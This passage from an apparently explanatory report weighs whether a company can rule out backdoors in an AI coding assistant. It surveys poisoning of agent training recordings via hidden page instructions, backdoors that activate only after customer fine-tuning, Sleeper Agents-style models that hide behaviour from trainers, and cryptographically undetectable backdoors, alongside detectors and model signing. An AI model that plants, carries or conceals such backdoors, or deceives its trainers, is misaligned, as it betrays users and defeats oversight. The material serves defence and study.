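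Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. If no example contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors, so the training does not directly act to remove it, though it can still fade as a side effect of other changes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks had no more effect. Three passes over 200 clean tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The researchers attribute this to the reward, since an agent can complete a task and still leak data. But the trigger never appeared in those 200 tasks, so there would have been no leaks for a different reward to penalize.

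The backdoors in the clean fine-tuning tests were unusually strong. The researchers had poisoned half of the examples used to backdoor the customer-service agents and a quarter of those for the browsing agents, and a backdoor planted with a smaller share of poisoned examples might fade sooner. But they used only plain data poisoning, and P could take extra steps to make a backdoor last.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the research behind the two backdoors in Microsoft's scanner tests, had already made the persistence of backdoors a central worry. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing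 it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Those researchers added their backdoors to models that already existed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which Reese and colleagues also summarise, studied poisoned pretraining data instead. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The simplest, which made the model useless, survived at 0.001%. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' agents still issued malicious commands after three stages of clean training.

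Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors, but the company can't confirm that P's backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger, just as it can't with F's. It therefore can't leave P out of the claim just because it did its own fine-tuning.

Trusting P's intentions isn't enough either. Publishers increasingly train agents on recordings of a stronger agent, and in one attack from *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker hides instructions in a page that the stronger agent visits. The stronger agent follows them, and a model trained on the recording learns to do the same. When 2.3% of the recordings were poisoned this way, the trained agent leaked data in 92% of tasks that contained the hidden text, compared with 41% before the training. The best of four data screens caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned recordings and missed about 385. In a related experiment, 225 poisoned recordings were enough for a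 backdoor to begin working.

### Triggers built into a model's representations

P can also plant a backdoor without deciding what the finished system should do wrong. Many base models are encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers (a representation) that somebody else's classifier then uses. Reese and colleagues describe BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders of this type. The attacker trains the encoder f so that any image x with the trigger t on it gets nearly the same representation as a chosen reference image r:

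f(x ⊕ t) ≈ f(r).

A customer then trains a classifier g on top of f, using clean data. The classifier sees only representations, so

g(f(x ⊕ t)) ≈ g(f(r)),

and the system gives every image with the trigger whatever label it gives r. If r is a photograph of a truck, a system that recognises trucks will call all such images trucks. The attacker needs no access to the customer's data or classifier. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, cite a similar attack on language models, which ties the trigger to an output representation that the attacker fixes in advance.

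The argument holds as long as the customer leaves the encoder unchanged. Training the encoder as well can weaken the link between t and r, but given the persistence results, the customer can't rely on this. Scanning the encoder for the attack before use is also difficult, because many detectors look for an input that forces one particular label, and an encoder has no labels until somebody attaches a classifier.

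### Backdoors that wait for the user's training

The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* worked as soon as the base model was published. P could instead build one that does nothing until a customer adapts the model. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this for visual prompt learning, a way to give an image classifier a new task that takes little compute. The customer leaves the weights frozen and learns a border of pixels that, when put around every image, steers the classifier towards the new task. The customer also assigns some of the classifier's old output classes to the new labels.

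In BadBone, the attacker rehearses this process by learning a border on images like the customer's, then trains the base model to misclassify images that have both that border and the trigger, a small white square. The customer later learns their own border on their own data. On CIFAR-10, a backdoored ResNet-50 then gave the attacker's answer for 98.66% of images with the trigger, compared with 12.44% for an unmodified network adapted in the same way. The attacker had trained the backdoored network on images similar to the customer's, so it was also much more accurate on the customer's task (91% compared with 52%), and a customer choosing between the two would have picked it.

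The backdoor appeared to be inactive before adaptation. Yang and colleagues put the white square on photographs from ImageNet, the dataset the networks were originally trained on, and both the backdoored network and a clean one gave the target answer for 0.10% of them. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this is about the rate one would expect if the square had no effect.

Two other figures in the paper make this test less convincing. The backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of the ImageNet photographs with the square, exactly the clean network's rate, but about 28% of those without it. Covering part of a photograph shouldn't make it easier for a network to recognise, so at least one of these figures may be wrong. The success rates after adaptation don't depend on either figure.

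Three published detectors were run on six models, which covered three network designs and two versions of the attack. Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of them. MNTD trains 50 classifiers to recognise backdoored networks and counts how many flag a given model. Nearly all of them flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models, but between 2% and 40% flagged each of the other four.

All three detectors failed even though the researchers ran them on the adapted models, with the learned border in place and only the trigger missing. This contradicts the explanation in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* that the detectors ran too early, while the backdoor was inactive. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

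Defences meant to remove the backdoor did little better. One, NAD, retrained the base model on clean images, but the backdoor in ResNet-50 still succeeded 99.10% of the time. Another, CLP, suppressed the backdoor in a smaller network but cut the network's accuracy on the customer's task from 78% to 52%.

BadBone has limits that matter to the coding assistant. The attacker has to know roughly what the customer will use the model for. A stand-in dataset of similar photographs worked well, but when the attacker prepared with photographs of faces, the adapted model classified only 11.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, barely above chance. The customer also has to use the supplier's recommended mapping from old classes to new labels. The experiments cover only image classifiers with frozen weights. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

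*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies a language model that a company will fine-tune. The attacker doesn't know the company's data. While preparing the model, the attacker simulates the company's fine-tuning and trains the model to behave well before the simulated fine-tuning and badly after it. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights during this preparation, so that the result depends less on how the company trains.

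One planted behaviour was to mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of answers did so. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 65.3% did for Phi-2, a small open model, and 27.5% for an even smaller Llama model. Another planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the version of Llama-3.2-3B with this behaviour planted complied with 3.1% of them, slightly less than the original model. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it complied with 94.7%. The original complied with 24.2% after the same fine-tuning, which weakens safeguards even when nothing has been planted.

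Once fine-tuning had activated these behaviours, they appeared on ordinary prompts without a trigger. But Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version in which the advertisement appears only when the prompt contains a keyword. P could use that design to give the coding assistant a backdoor that needs both the company's fine-tuning and the special comment.

The attack is less reliable than the paper's claim of "strong robustness" suggests. After fine-tuning on medical questions with the standard settings, the small Llama model inserted the advertisement in 43.6% of answers. The rate fell to 8.8% when the customer trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, and to 0.6% when the customer doubled the learning rate. No model in the study had more than 3 billion parameters. But an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of users can accept many failures, and P could test the common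 settings in advance.

The preparation also lowered benchmark scores, in one case from 76.3% to 66.5% on a test of science questions. The attacker had started from somebody else's published model, so a user could have noticed the loss by comparing the two models' scores. If P had trained the model from scratch, the user would have no original to compare it with.

### Whether to scan the base model or the adapted one

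A claim about the coding assistant needs a scan of the adapted model. A clean scan of P's release is evidence only about that file, and a backdoor of the kind Gloaguen and colleagues built may show no sign there. The company also has to repeat the scan after every round of fine-tuning, because each round produces a model that nobody has checked.

Scanning the base model is still worthwhile. If the scan finds a backdoor, the company saves the cost of adapting the model and knows that its own data wasn't responsible. Further training might also remove evidence of a backdoor without removing the backdoor itself. For instance, Microsoft's scanner depends on the model reproducing poisoned examples, and after further training a model may reproduce its latest training data instead. The company should scan both models, but if it can scan only one, it should scan the adapted model, because only that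 scan can substitute for the other.

A checker can look for dormant behaviour early with little compute. Gloaguen and colleagues found that it emerges within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and they suggest adding noise to the weights, or storing them at lower precision, as a quicker way to bring it out. If the checker uses trial fine-tuning, the choice of data matters. After fine-tuning on a version of Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions, the two models inserted the advertisement in only 0.1% and 0.6% of answers, so a trial on such data could miss the behaviour. The company should run the trial on a sample of its own data, with the settings it intends to use.

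None of this helps unless the scan can find a backdoor in the adapted model. Subtracting P's weights from the adapted model's would show only what the company's fine-tuning changed. *Malice in Agentland* tested a detector called Watch the Weights, which starts from such a subtraction and then monitors the running model for unusual activity. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless browsing tasks, so a flag from it would give the company no evidence about P. The researchers attributed the false alarms to the clean data they had used to set what counted as normal activity.

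### Searching for a trigger without a clean copy

Trigger inversion needs no reference model. It starts from an answer that an attacker might want and works back to an input that produces it. For an image classifier f, the checker solves the following problem for each label j:

t_j = the patch t that minimises [average over images x of loss(f(x ⊕ t), j) + λ·size(t)].

The loss is low when the patch makes the model output label j, the second term favours small patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. If a tiny patch can force one label while every other label needs a large one, the model may have a backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for this difference by comparing patch sizes across the labels of one model, rather than comparing two models.

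Language models make the search harder. An optimiser can improve an image patch by changing its pixels slightly, but it can't change a token slightly. Piccolo, the tool Kaneko used to look for trigger strings, avoids this problem by representing words in a form that can vary continuously. The checker also has to choose which output to search for a trigger for, and while a classifier has a short list of labels, a language model can produce any text.

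The TrojAI programme tested such methods for years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019. Its aim was to develop detectors for models that an organisation gets from someone else. The National Institute of Standards and Technology led the testing. It built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the competing teams' detectors on models that the teams had never seen.

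The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had a set of similar models to learn from, but the oddities became too faint in large models. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful of the two, especially as the models grew, although it takes much more computation.

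In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly on the 12 test models, each rating every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector that guessed at random would do this on average once in 924 attempts, so the scores weren't luck. But the testers had added the backdoors by fine-tuning existing models, with fixed phrases as both triggers and responses. They used a model only if each of its backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The teams could also tune their detectors on 12 other models made in the same way, and the company has no such practice set for P's model.

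The testers later ran the four detectors on models from the same round whose backdoors fell short of 95%. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, detectors lost little accuracy when the backdoors were much less reliable. The language-model result is more relevant to the coding assistant, but it involved very few models.

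How well inversion works also depends on the form of the trigger. In a 2024 competition, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier and asked entrants to reconstruct the triggers. They showed the reconstructions to 100 people, who had to pick the right trigger from eight options. A method from the TrojAI testers came second. Using its reconstructions, 92% of people correctly identified a clownfish sticker and 85% identified a fork somewhere in the picture. Only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture spread over the whole image, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The method had been developed mainly for stickers, and most of the other entrants also did badly on textures.

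Inversion can also find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that clean models often learn shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, which behave like backdoors and caused false alarms throughout the programme. When inversion finds a trigger in P's model, the company should fix or reject the model, but it can't conclude that P is malicious.

Language-model backdoors leave a trace in the activations. The TrojAI testers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect when a backdoor was active in 40 of their models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.935, and most of the signal was present by the fourth layer. The average was 0.865 for backdoors whose response could come anywhere after the trigger, rather than immediately after it. Training a probe requires prompts that contain the trigger, so the method can monitor a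 known backdoor but can't discover P's.

Most of the TrojAI backdoors were not built to defeat the best detectors. Reese and colleagues write that the programme did only limited work on advanced attacks, and they list triggers that adapt to defences as an unsolved problem. They also warn that detectors tended to fit the peculiarities of each round and were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues regard detection in today's large language models as unsolved.

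### How far a claim can reach P

The best case for covering P in part is that P's backdoor has to survive whatever customers do to the model, and the TrojAI detectors did best against language-model backdoors that nearly always worked. P also gives everyone the same file, which thousands of users can scan with methods P has never seen, and P can't alter the copies they already have. On this argument, the company could scan the base and adapted models and claim that P didn't plant a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed response, while only assuming that P didn't plant a subtler backdoor.

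The argument overestimates how hard it is to make a backdoor last. In *Malice in Agentland*, backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning survived clean fine-tuning. P therefore doesn't need a design that scanners can detect to make a backdoor last, and the backdoor may not need to work 95% of the time. P can also keep a backdoor dormant in the file that everyone scans, or use a cryptographic construction that no practical inspection of the weights can reveal.

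Even for fixed phrases, the evidence does not cover everything P could have done. The backdoors in the language-model round, like those in Microsoft's study, came from fine-tuning, whereas P could have planted the same phrase early in pretraining. The scans could cover a P who trained the model honestly, then used fine-tuning to add a simple backdoor of the kind the detectors have caught, without trying to evade them. The company cannot know that P would have done it that way, so it has to exclude P by assumption and report the scans as evidence about that one case.

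## Can a claim cover someone who controls the whole of training?

When the contractor T runs all of the training, the company has little to examine beyond the finished model. Detectors fall short against F and P partly because nobody has built a good enough one yet. The problem is worse against T because cryptography shows that no practical detector can exist for some kinds of model.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir started this line of research with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the firm could train the classifier so that changing a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, turns any refusal into an approval. It could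 then sell this service to applicants.

A backdoor of this kind consists of two procedures. The first trains the backdoored model h̃ and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. If the possible answers are +1 and −1, then h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The trigger can vary with the input, rather than being one fixed phrase or sticker.

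To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues compare h̃ with a model h that comes from an honest run of the same training algorithm. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives nearly the same results on both:

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] | is negligible.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient test that can only send inputs and read outputs is as likely to flag a cleanly trained network as a backdoored one, up to a negligible difference. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for tests that can also read the weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and a difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that size.

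### A trigger that only the key holder can write

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that responds when an input passes a secret checksum. With an n-bit checksum, a given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the attacker can make any input pass by changing at most n of its numbers. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find this backdoor, but anyone who reads the network can work out the checksum and use the backdoor too.

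Digital signatures solve the attacker's problem. Software publishers use them to let customers verify that an update is genuine. The publisher keeps a private signing key and gives everyone a verification key. The publisher uses the signing key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the two match. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a practical amount of time, even after seeing many signed messages.

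The backdoored model treats each input as having three parts (w, y, σ). Here w is the content, y is a single bit that selects the answer the attacker wants, and σ is a space where a signature can go. The model then works as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), h̃ gives the answer that y selects.
- Otherwise, h̃ gives the same answer as the clean model h.

The model contains only the verification key, and T keeps the signing key.

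Suppose an efficient tester without the signing key found an input on which h and h̃ disagree. The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the tester's input must contain one. The tester would then have forged a signature, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. The argument still holds if the tester reads the weights of h̃, because a verification key is safe to publish.

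This construction works on any classifier, since a neural network can carry out any computation that a digital circuit can, including a signature check. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proofs concern models that output a class or a number, but the signature check doesn't depend on the form of the output, so the idea should also work for a model that writes code.

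A backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient procedure can find an input that triggers it without the key, even with access to the weights. The signature backdoor has this property because finding such an input would mean forging a signature. It therefore defeats tests that depend on finding an input that makes the model misbehave, including red-teaming, Microsoft's scanner and the trigger inversion methods from the TrojAI programme.

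Kaneko cites another construction, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), that writes a secret trigger rule directly into the weights. A key can stay hidden there because it did not enter the network through labels, the only channel Kaneko's theorem covers.

A tester who cannot trigger a signature backdoor may still be able to see it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the verification procedure, and they acknowledge that someone who reads the network might recognise it. They also show that certain signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and look more like the result of training, but they could not prove that this makes the backdoor white-box undetectable. A tester who found the procedure could run it on every input and reject any that carried a valid signature.

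Fine-tuning the delivered model may not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the model's errors. On inputs without a valid signature, the signature check always returns "no", and with common types of unit, a small change to the check's weights doesn't affect the output. Training therefore leaves those weights unchanged while it adjusts the rest of the network.

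Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent. The trainer combines three copies of the network by majority vote. A change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so it never changes the outcome of the vote and the gradient is zero. A company that fine-tuned such a network would notice that it learned nothing, which makes this less of a practical threat. A signature check that stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned normally would be much harder to notice.

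### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

For some learning algorithms, T can plant a backdoor that even a full reading of the weights does not reveal. The main example uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never changes them. Hidden unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

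Here gᵢ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, bᵢ is a random shift, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of gᵢ and x, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The algorithm then learns an output weight wᵢ for each unit, and the network's output is the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Everything else proceeds honestly. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds s to an input. Inside each cosine, this adds 2π(k + ½) for some whole number k, which is an odd multiple of π and so reverses the sign:

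φᵢ(x + s) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

Every hidden unit changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer unless the sum was almost zero. This works whatever output weights the algorithm learned, so the trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm that the buyer specified, even an algorithm designed to resist manipulated inputs. Most entries of s can be zero, so the attacker has to change only a small part of the input.

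Along the direction of s, the tampered vectors cluster in evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Perpendicular to s, they look like ordinary random vectors. Telling them from ordinary random vectors without knowing s is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption schemes on them.

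If that belief is right, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered network from an honest one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the trainer's random numbers. A proof that T ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would miss this backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its undetectability depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in random data.

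Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The company could learn the key, s, from a single incident, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker altered it can subtract the original from the altered version to get s. They can then alter any other input in the same way.

The construction also depends on a hidden layer that training does not change. Developers usually start from random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training, and they call their result a proof of concept.

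### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer is again random and frozen. It is a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, so it compresses n input numbers into m. The trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

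A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network gives almost the same output. This backdoor keeps the answer the same instead of flipping it, which could help an attacker get an altered input past a screening system.

The trainer's method is slightly more likely to produce matrices for which many vectors like z would work. But nearly all random matrices have about the same number of such vectors, so the tampered matrices follow almost the same distribution as honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, however much computing power it uses, can distinguish the two with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. They call this property statistical undetectability. Limits on computing power matter only for using the backdoor, because someone without z would have to solve hard lattice problems to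 find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

The proof works only if the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. That rules out most ordinary classifiers, which compress their data again at the end to produce one number per class. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns small greyscale pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that the pictures can be compared. A simple classifier using those lists was about 89% accurate, so the restrictions had not made the network useless.

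The theorem guarantees little for a network this small. Its first layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, where 1 would mean a test could always tell the two kinds of network apart. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the true figure for networks of practical size to later work.

The researchers also searched single-layer networks for a vector that worked as well as the secret one. The outputs for x and x + z were hundreds of millions of times closer than those for any pair of inputs that three search algorithms could find. But a backdoor that strong falls outside the theorem, because the tampered and honest matrices are no longer statistically indistinguishable. The researchers think efficient tests would probably still miss it, but they have not proved this.

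Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the random-features backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than the ones the key provides. T could hide this backdoor from everyone and still gain little from it, because the honest version of the network is just as easy to fool. A claim that nobody planted a backdoor would still be false.

Another approach drops the restrictions on the network but needs much stronger cryptography. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) considers a trainer who trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, or rewrites it to make its workings hard to read. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. If this kind of obfuscation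 and one-way functions exist, the trainer can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and that observers cannot copy. The paper also outlines how similar ideas could apply to language models using steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text.

Researchers have candidate methods for this kind of obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as very inefficient and far from practical. The comparison also works only if the honest networks are obfuscated too. A company that expects a normal set of weights could refuse an obfuscated one.

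*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* studies models closer to those people use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it gives an undetectability result for pretrained image classifiers, based on the difficulty of sparse PCA, and supports it with extensive experiments. Like the random-features result, this one hides the backdoor only from efficient tests.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

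The company could stop trying to decide whether T's model has a backdoor and try to recognise a trigger when somebody sends one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They describe a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
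2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins this game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. It is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can do this whenever ε is small enough.

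With unlimited computing time, the defender can reach a confidence of at most about 1 − c·V·ε, where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns the functions in F can fit. If this bound is below one half, the defender does better by guessing. A richer class of functions can therefore be defended only against rarer changes.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, every efficiently learnable class of functions is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from a moderate number of examples in polynomial time. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from them. Since the original function f and the backdoored function f* seldom disagree, the sample probably contains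 no input on which they do, so the new function resembles f even if the suspect is f*. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input in question if most of the learned functions disagree with the suspect function on it.

Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. One example is decision trees, which compute their output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. If the tree is of moderate size and all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input for a backdoor trigger just by counting the tests it goes through. A tree needs a long branch to single out a rare input, and ordinary inputs seldom end up on long branches, so a high count suggests a trigger.

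By contrast, Christiano and colleagues show that polynomial-size circuits, which cover essentially everything a computer can work out in a reasonable number of steps, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the honest function is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored program gives the same answers except at x*, where it gives the opposite one. It contains a modified key that works everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the honest answer there. Because both answers at x* look equally plausible, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing at random.

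Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so this negative result also applies to networks in general. A narrower family of networks might still be defendable. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated function, but they are discussing models that might learn to deceive their developers without anyone intending it. T can do things that ordinary training would not.

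The positive result is also hard to apply to T, because the trigger is random in this game and T would choose its own. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily. They also make the attacker commit to f before seeing x*. Without that requirement, if every function in F output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could make f output 1 only on x*, and f* only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with a different input, and couldn't tell which function it had.

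The coding assistant shows why the rule matters. A learner's guarantee covers typical inputs, and T's special comment may not resemble any of them. Functions learned from ordinary projects could differ from the assistant on a strange comment for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, or match it by chance.

### Backdoors in the architecture

T may also design the network. In an architectural backdoor, the trigger rule comes from the arrangement of layers and connections rather than from the trained weights. The signature construction can work partly this way, since it adds a verification circuit beside the original network and a switch that selects which of the two controls the output. Retraining changes the weights but not the arrangement, so it can leave such a structure in place.

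Kaneko's theorem does not apply here, because Kaneko assumes that the architecture does not depend on the trigger rule. But the company can specify the architecture itself and check that the delivered model matches, which would prevent much of this kind of attack. Comparing two designs is far easier than searching for a hidden behaviour. T could still put the trigger rule in the weights, as the attacker in BadNets did.

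### What the proofs mean for a real model

A sceptic could say that none of these results shows a contractor hiding a backdoor from a careful inspection of a modern language model. The signature construction applies to any model, but the backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. The proofs of white-box undetectability cover particular kinds of network or require obfuscation that is too slow to use. The results come from proofs and research demonstrations, not from sabotage found in a product. A contractor who wanted to sabotage the coding assistant could also use ordinary data poisoning, which takes less skill and has worked in many experiments.

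These are good reasons to doubt that T would use cryptography, but a claim that covers T has to rule out the backdoors T could plant, not just show that they are unlikely. How likely they are depends on T's skill and motives, which a scan of the model does not measure. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, since nobody would expect to find a white-box undetectable backdoor by examining models.

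The effect of a clean scan can be written as

odds of a backdoor after the scan = odds before × Pr[clean scan | backdoor] / Pr[clean scan | no backdoor].

A clean result from TokenScanner, for example, divided the odds of a backdoor by about 26 for attacks like those in its tests. But a clean result is almost equally likely with or without a white-box undetectable backdoor, so it barely changes the odds of one. Running more scans does not help, because any practical collection of efficient scans is itself an efficient scan. The company therefore still has to rely on what it assumed about T before scanning.

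If T hosts the assistant, the company sends prompts and gets code back but never receives the weights, so the sceptic's point about reading them does not apply. T then needs only a black-box undetectable backdoor. The signature construction provides one without a frozen layer or obfuscation, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

Even setting the cryptography aside, a no-backdoor claim should exclude T, who controls the whole of training. The company already can't cover an F who edits weights by hand, and with T it has no original model for comparison. T can also train the model to pass the buyer's detector if T knows which one the buyer will use.

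The company should still scan T's model, because a careless contractor might have used a method that scanners catch. It could also try to weaken any backdoor without looking for one, for instance by adding random noise to the inputs, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. That would support a claim about how the system behaves, not about whether anyone tampered with it. To claim that the model has no backdoor, the company has to state the assumption that T did not plant one. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model unchanged has to make the same assumption about the publisher.

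## What evidence can support leaving an attacker out?

No scan lets the company cover T or P, and its tests cover F and C only if those attackers used methods the tests can catch. The claim has to exclude all other attackers by assumption. The company could declare without evidence that it assumes its suppliers are honest. It could also gather evidence that a particular attacker was never able to plant a backdoor, so that readers don't have to rely only on the company's word.

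For an attacker A, the chance that the company has missed a backdoor is a product of three factors:

Pr[A planted a backdoor and the checks missed it] = Pr[A could plant one] × Pr[A did, if A could] × Pr[the checks missed it, if A did].

Provenance evidence lowers the first factor. Contracts and reputations are relevant to the second, which is hard to measure. Scans lower the third, but it stays close to 1 for a white-box undetectable backdoor. A declaration without supporting evidence changes none of the three.

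The best provenance evidence is that nobody held the attacker's position. If the company's own engineers write every fine-tuning example, there is no data vendor. If they adapt P's original model themselves, there is no F. Few companies that want a coding assistant could afford to remove P by pretraining their own model.

The company also has to know who its suppliers were, and many organisations don't. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, found that 78% of workshop participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations responded to the survey, so the percentage is a rough guide at best. According to the report, visibility is poor because a company that buys a finished AI service may see nothing of the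 data, training or infrastructure underneath.

### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same code, but changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

Comparing hashes reveals a small change to a model as surely as it reveals a complete retraining. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes BadEngram, an attack that altered about 0.02% of a model's parameters in a controlled experiment. A hash comparison would reveal that edit.

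The company needs to get the correct hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace a model on a hub may be able to replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature deals with this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models. The publisher lists every file in the release, including the weights and configuration files, with a hash for each. The publisher then signs the whole list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker who tampers with the release has these options:

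- Alter a file and leave the list alone. The file's hash no longer matches the list.
- Alter the file and correct the list. The publisher's signature no longer matches the list.
- Sign the corrected list with another key. The signature is valid, but it isn't the publisher's.

The last option fails only if the company checks whose signature it has. The OMS format also accepts bare keys and certificates that signers issue to themselves, which don't establish who signed until the company has confirmed the key some other way. Sigstore, a free signing service, can instead tie a signature to an account that the signer logs into. It records these signatures in a public log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. An entry in such a log could also give the company the independent date it needs to show that F's file is older than a particular scanner.

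A signature protects a model only from the moment of signing until somebody checks it. On its security blog, Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying the signature before every later use, including when the model is uploaded to a hub. Current practice is to sign later. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication in the company's own catalogue. A prototype that OpenSSF helped build for the model hub Kaggle signs models automatically during upload. If someone tampered with the weights before then, the tampered file would get a genuine signature.

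It also matters who signed the file. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, which confirms that the file is the one NVIDIA published. They still have to trust NVIDIA to have produced that file faithfully from Meta's weights.

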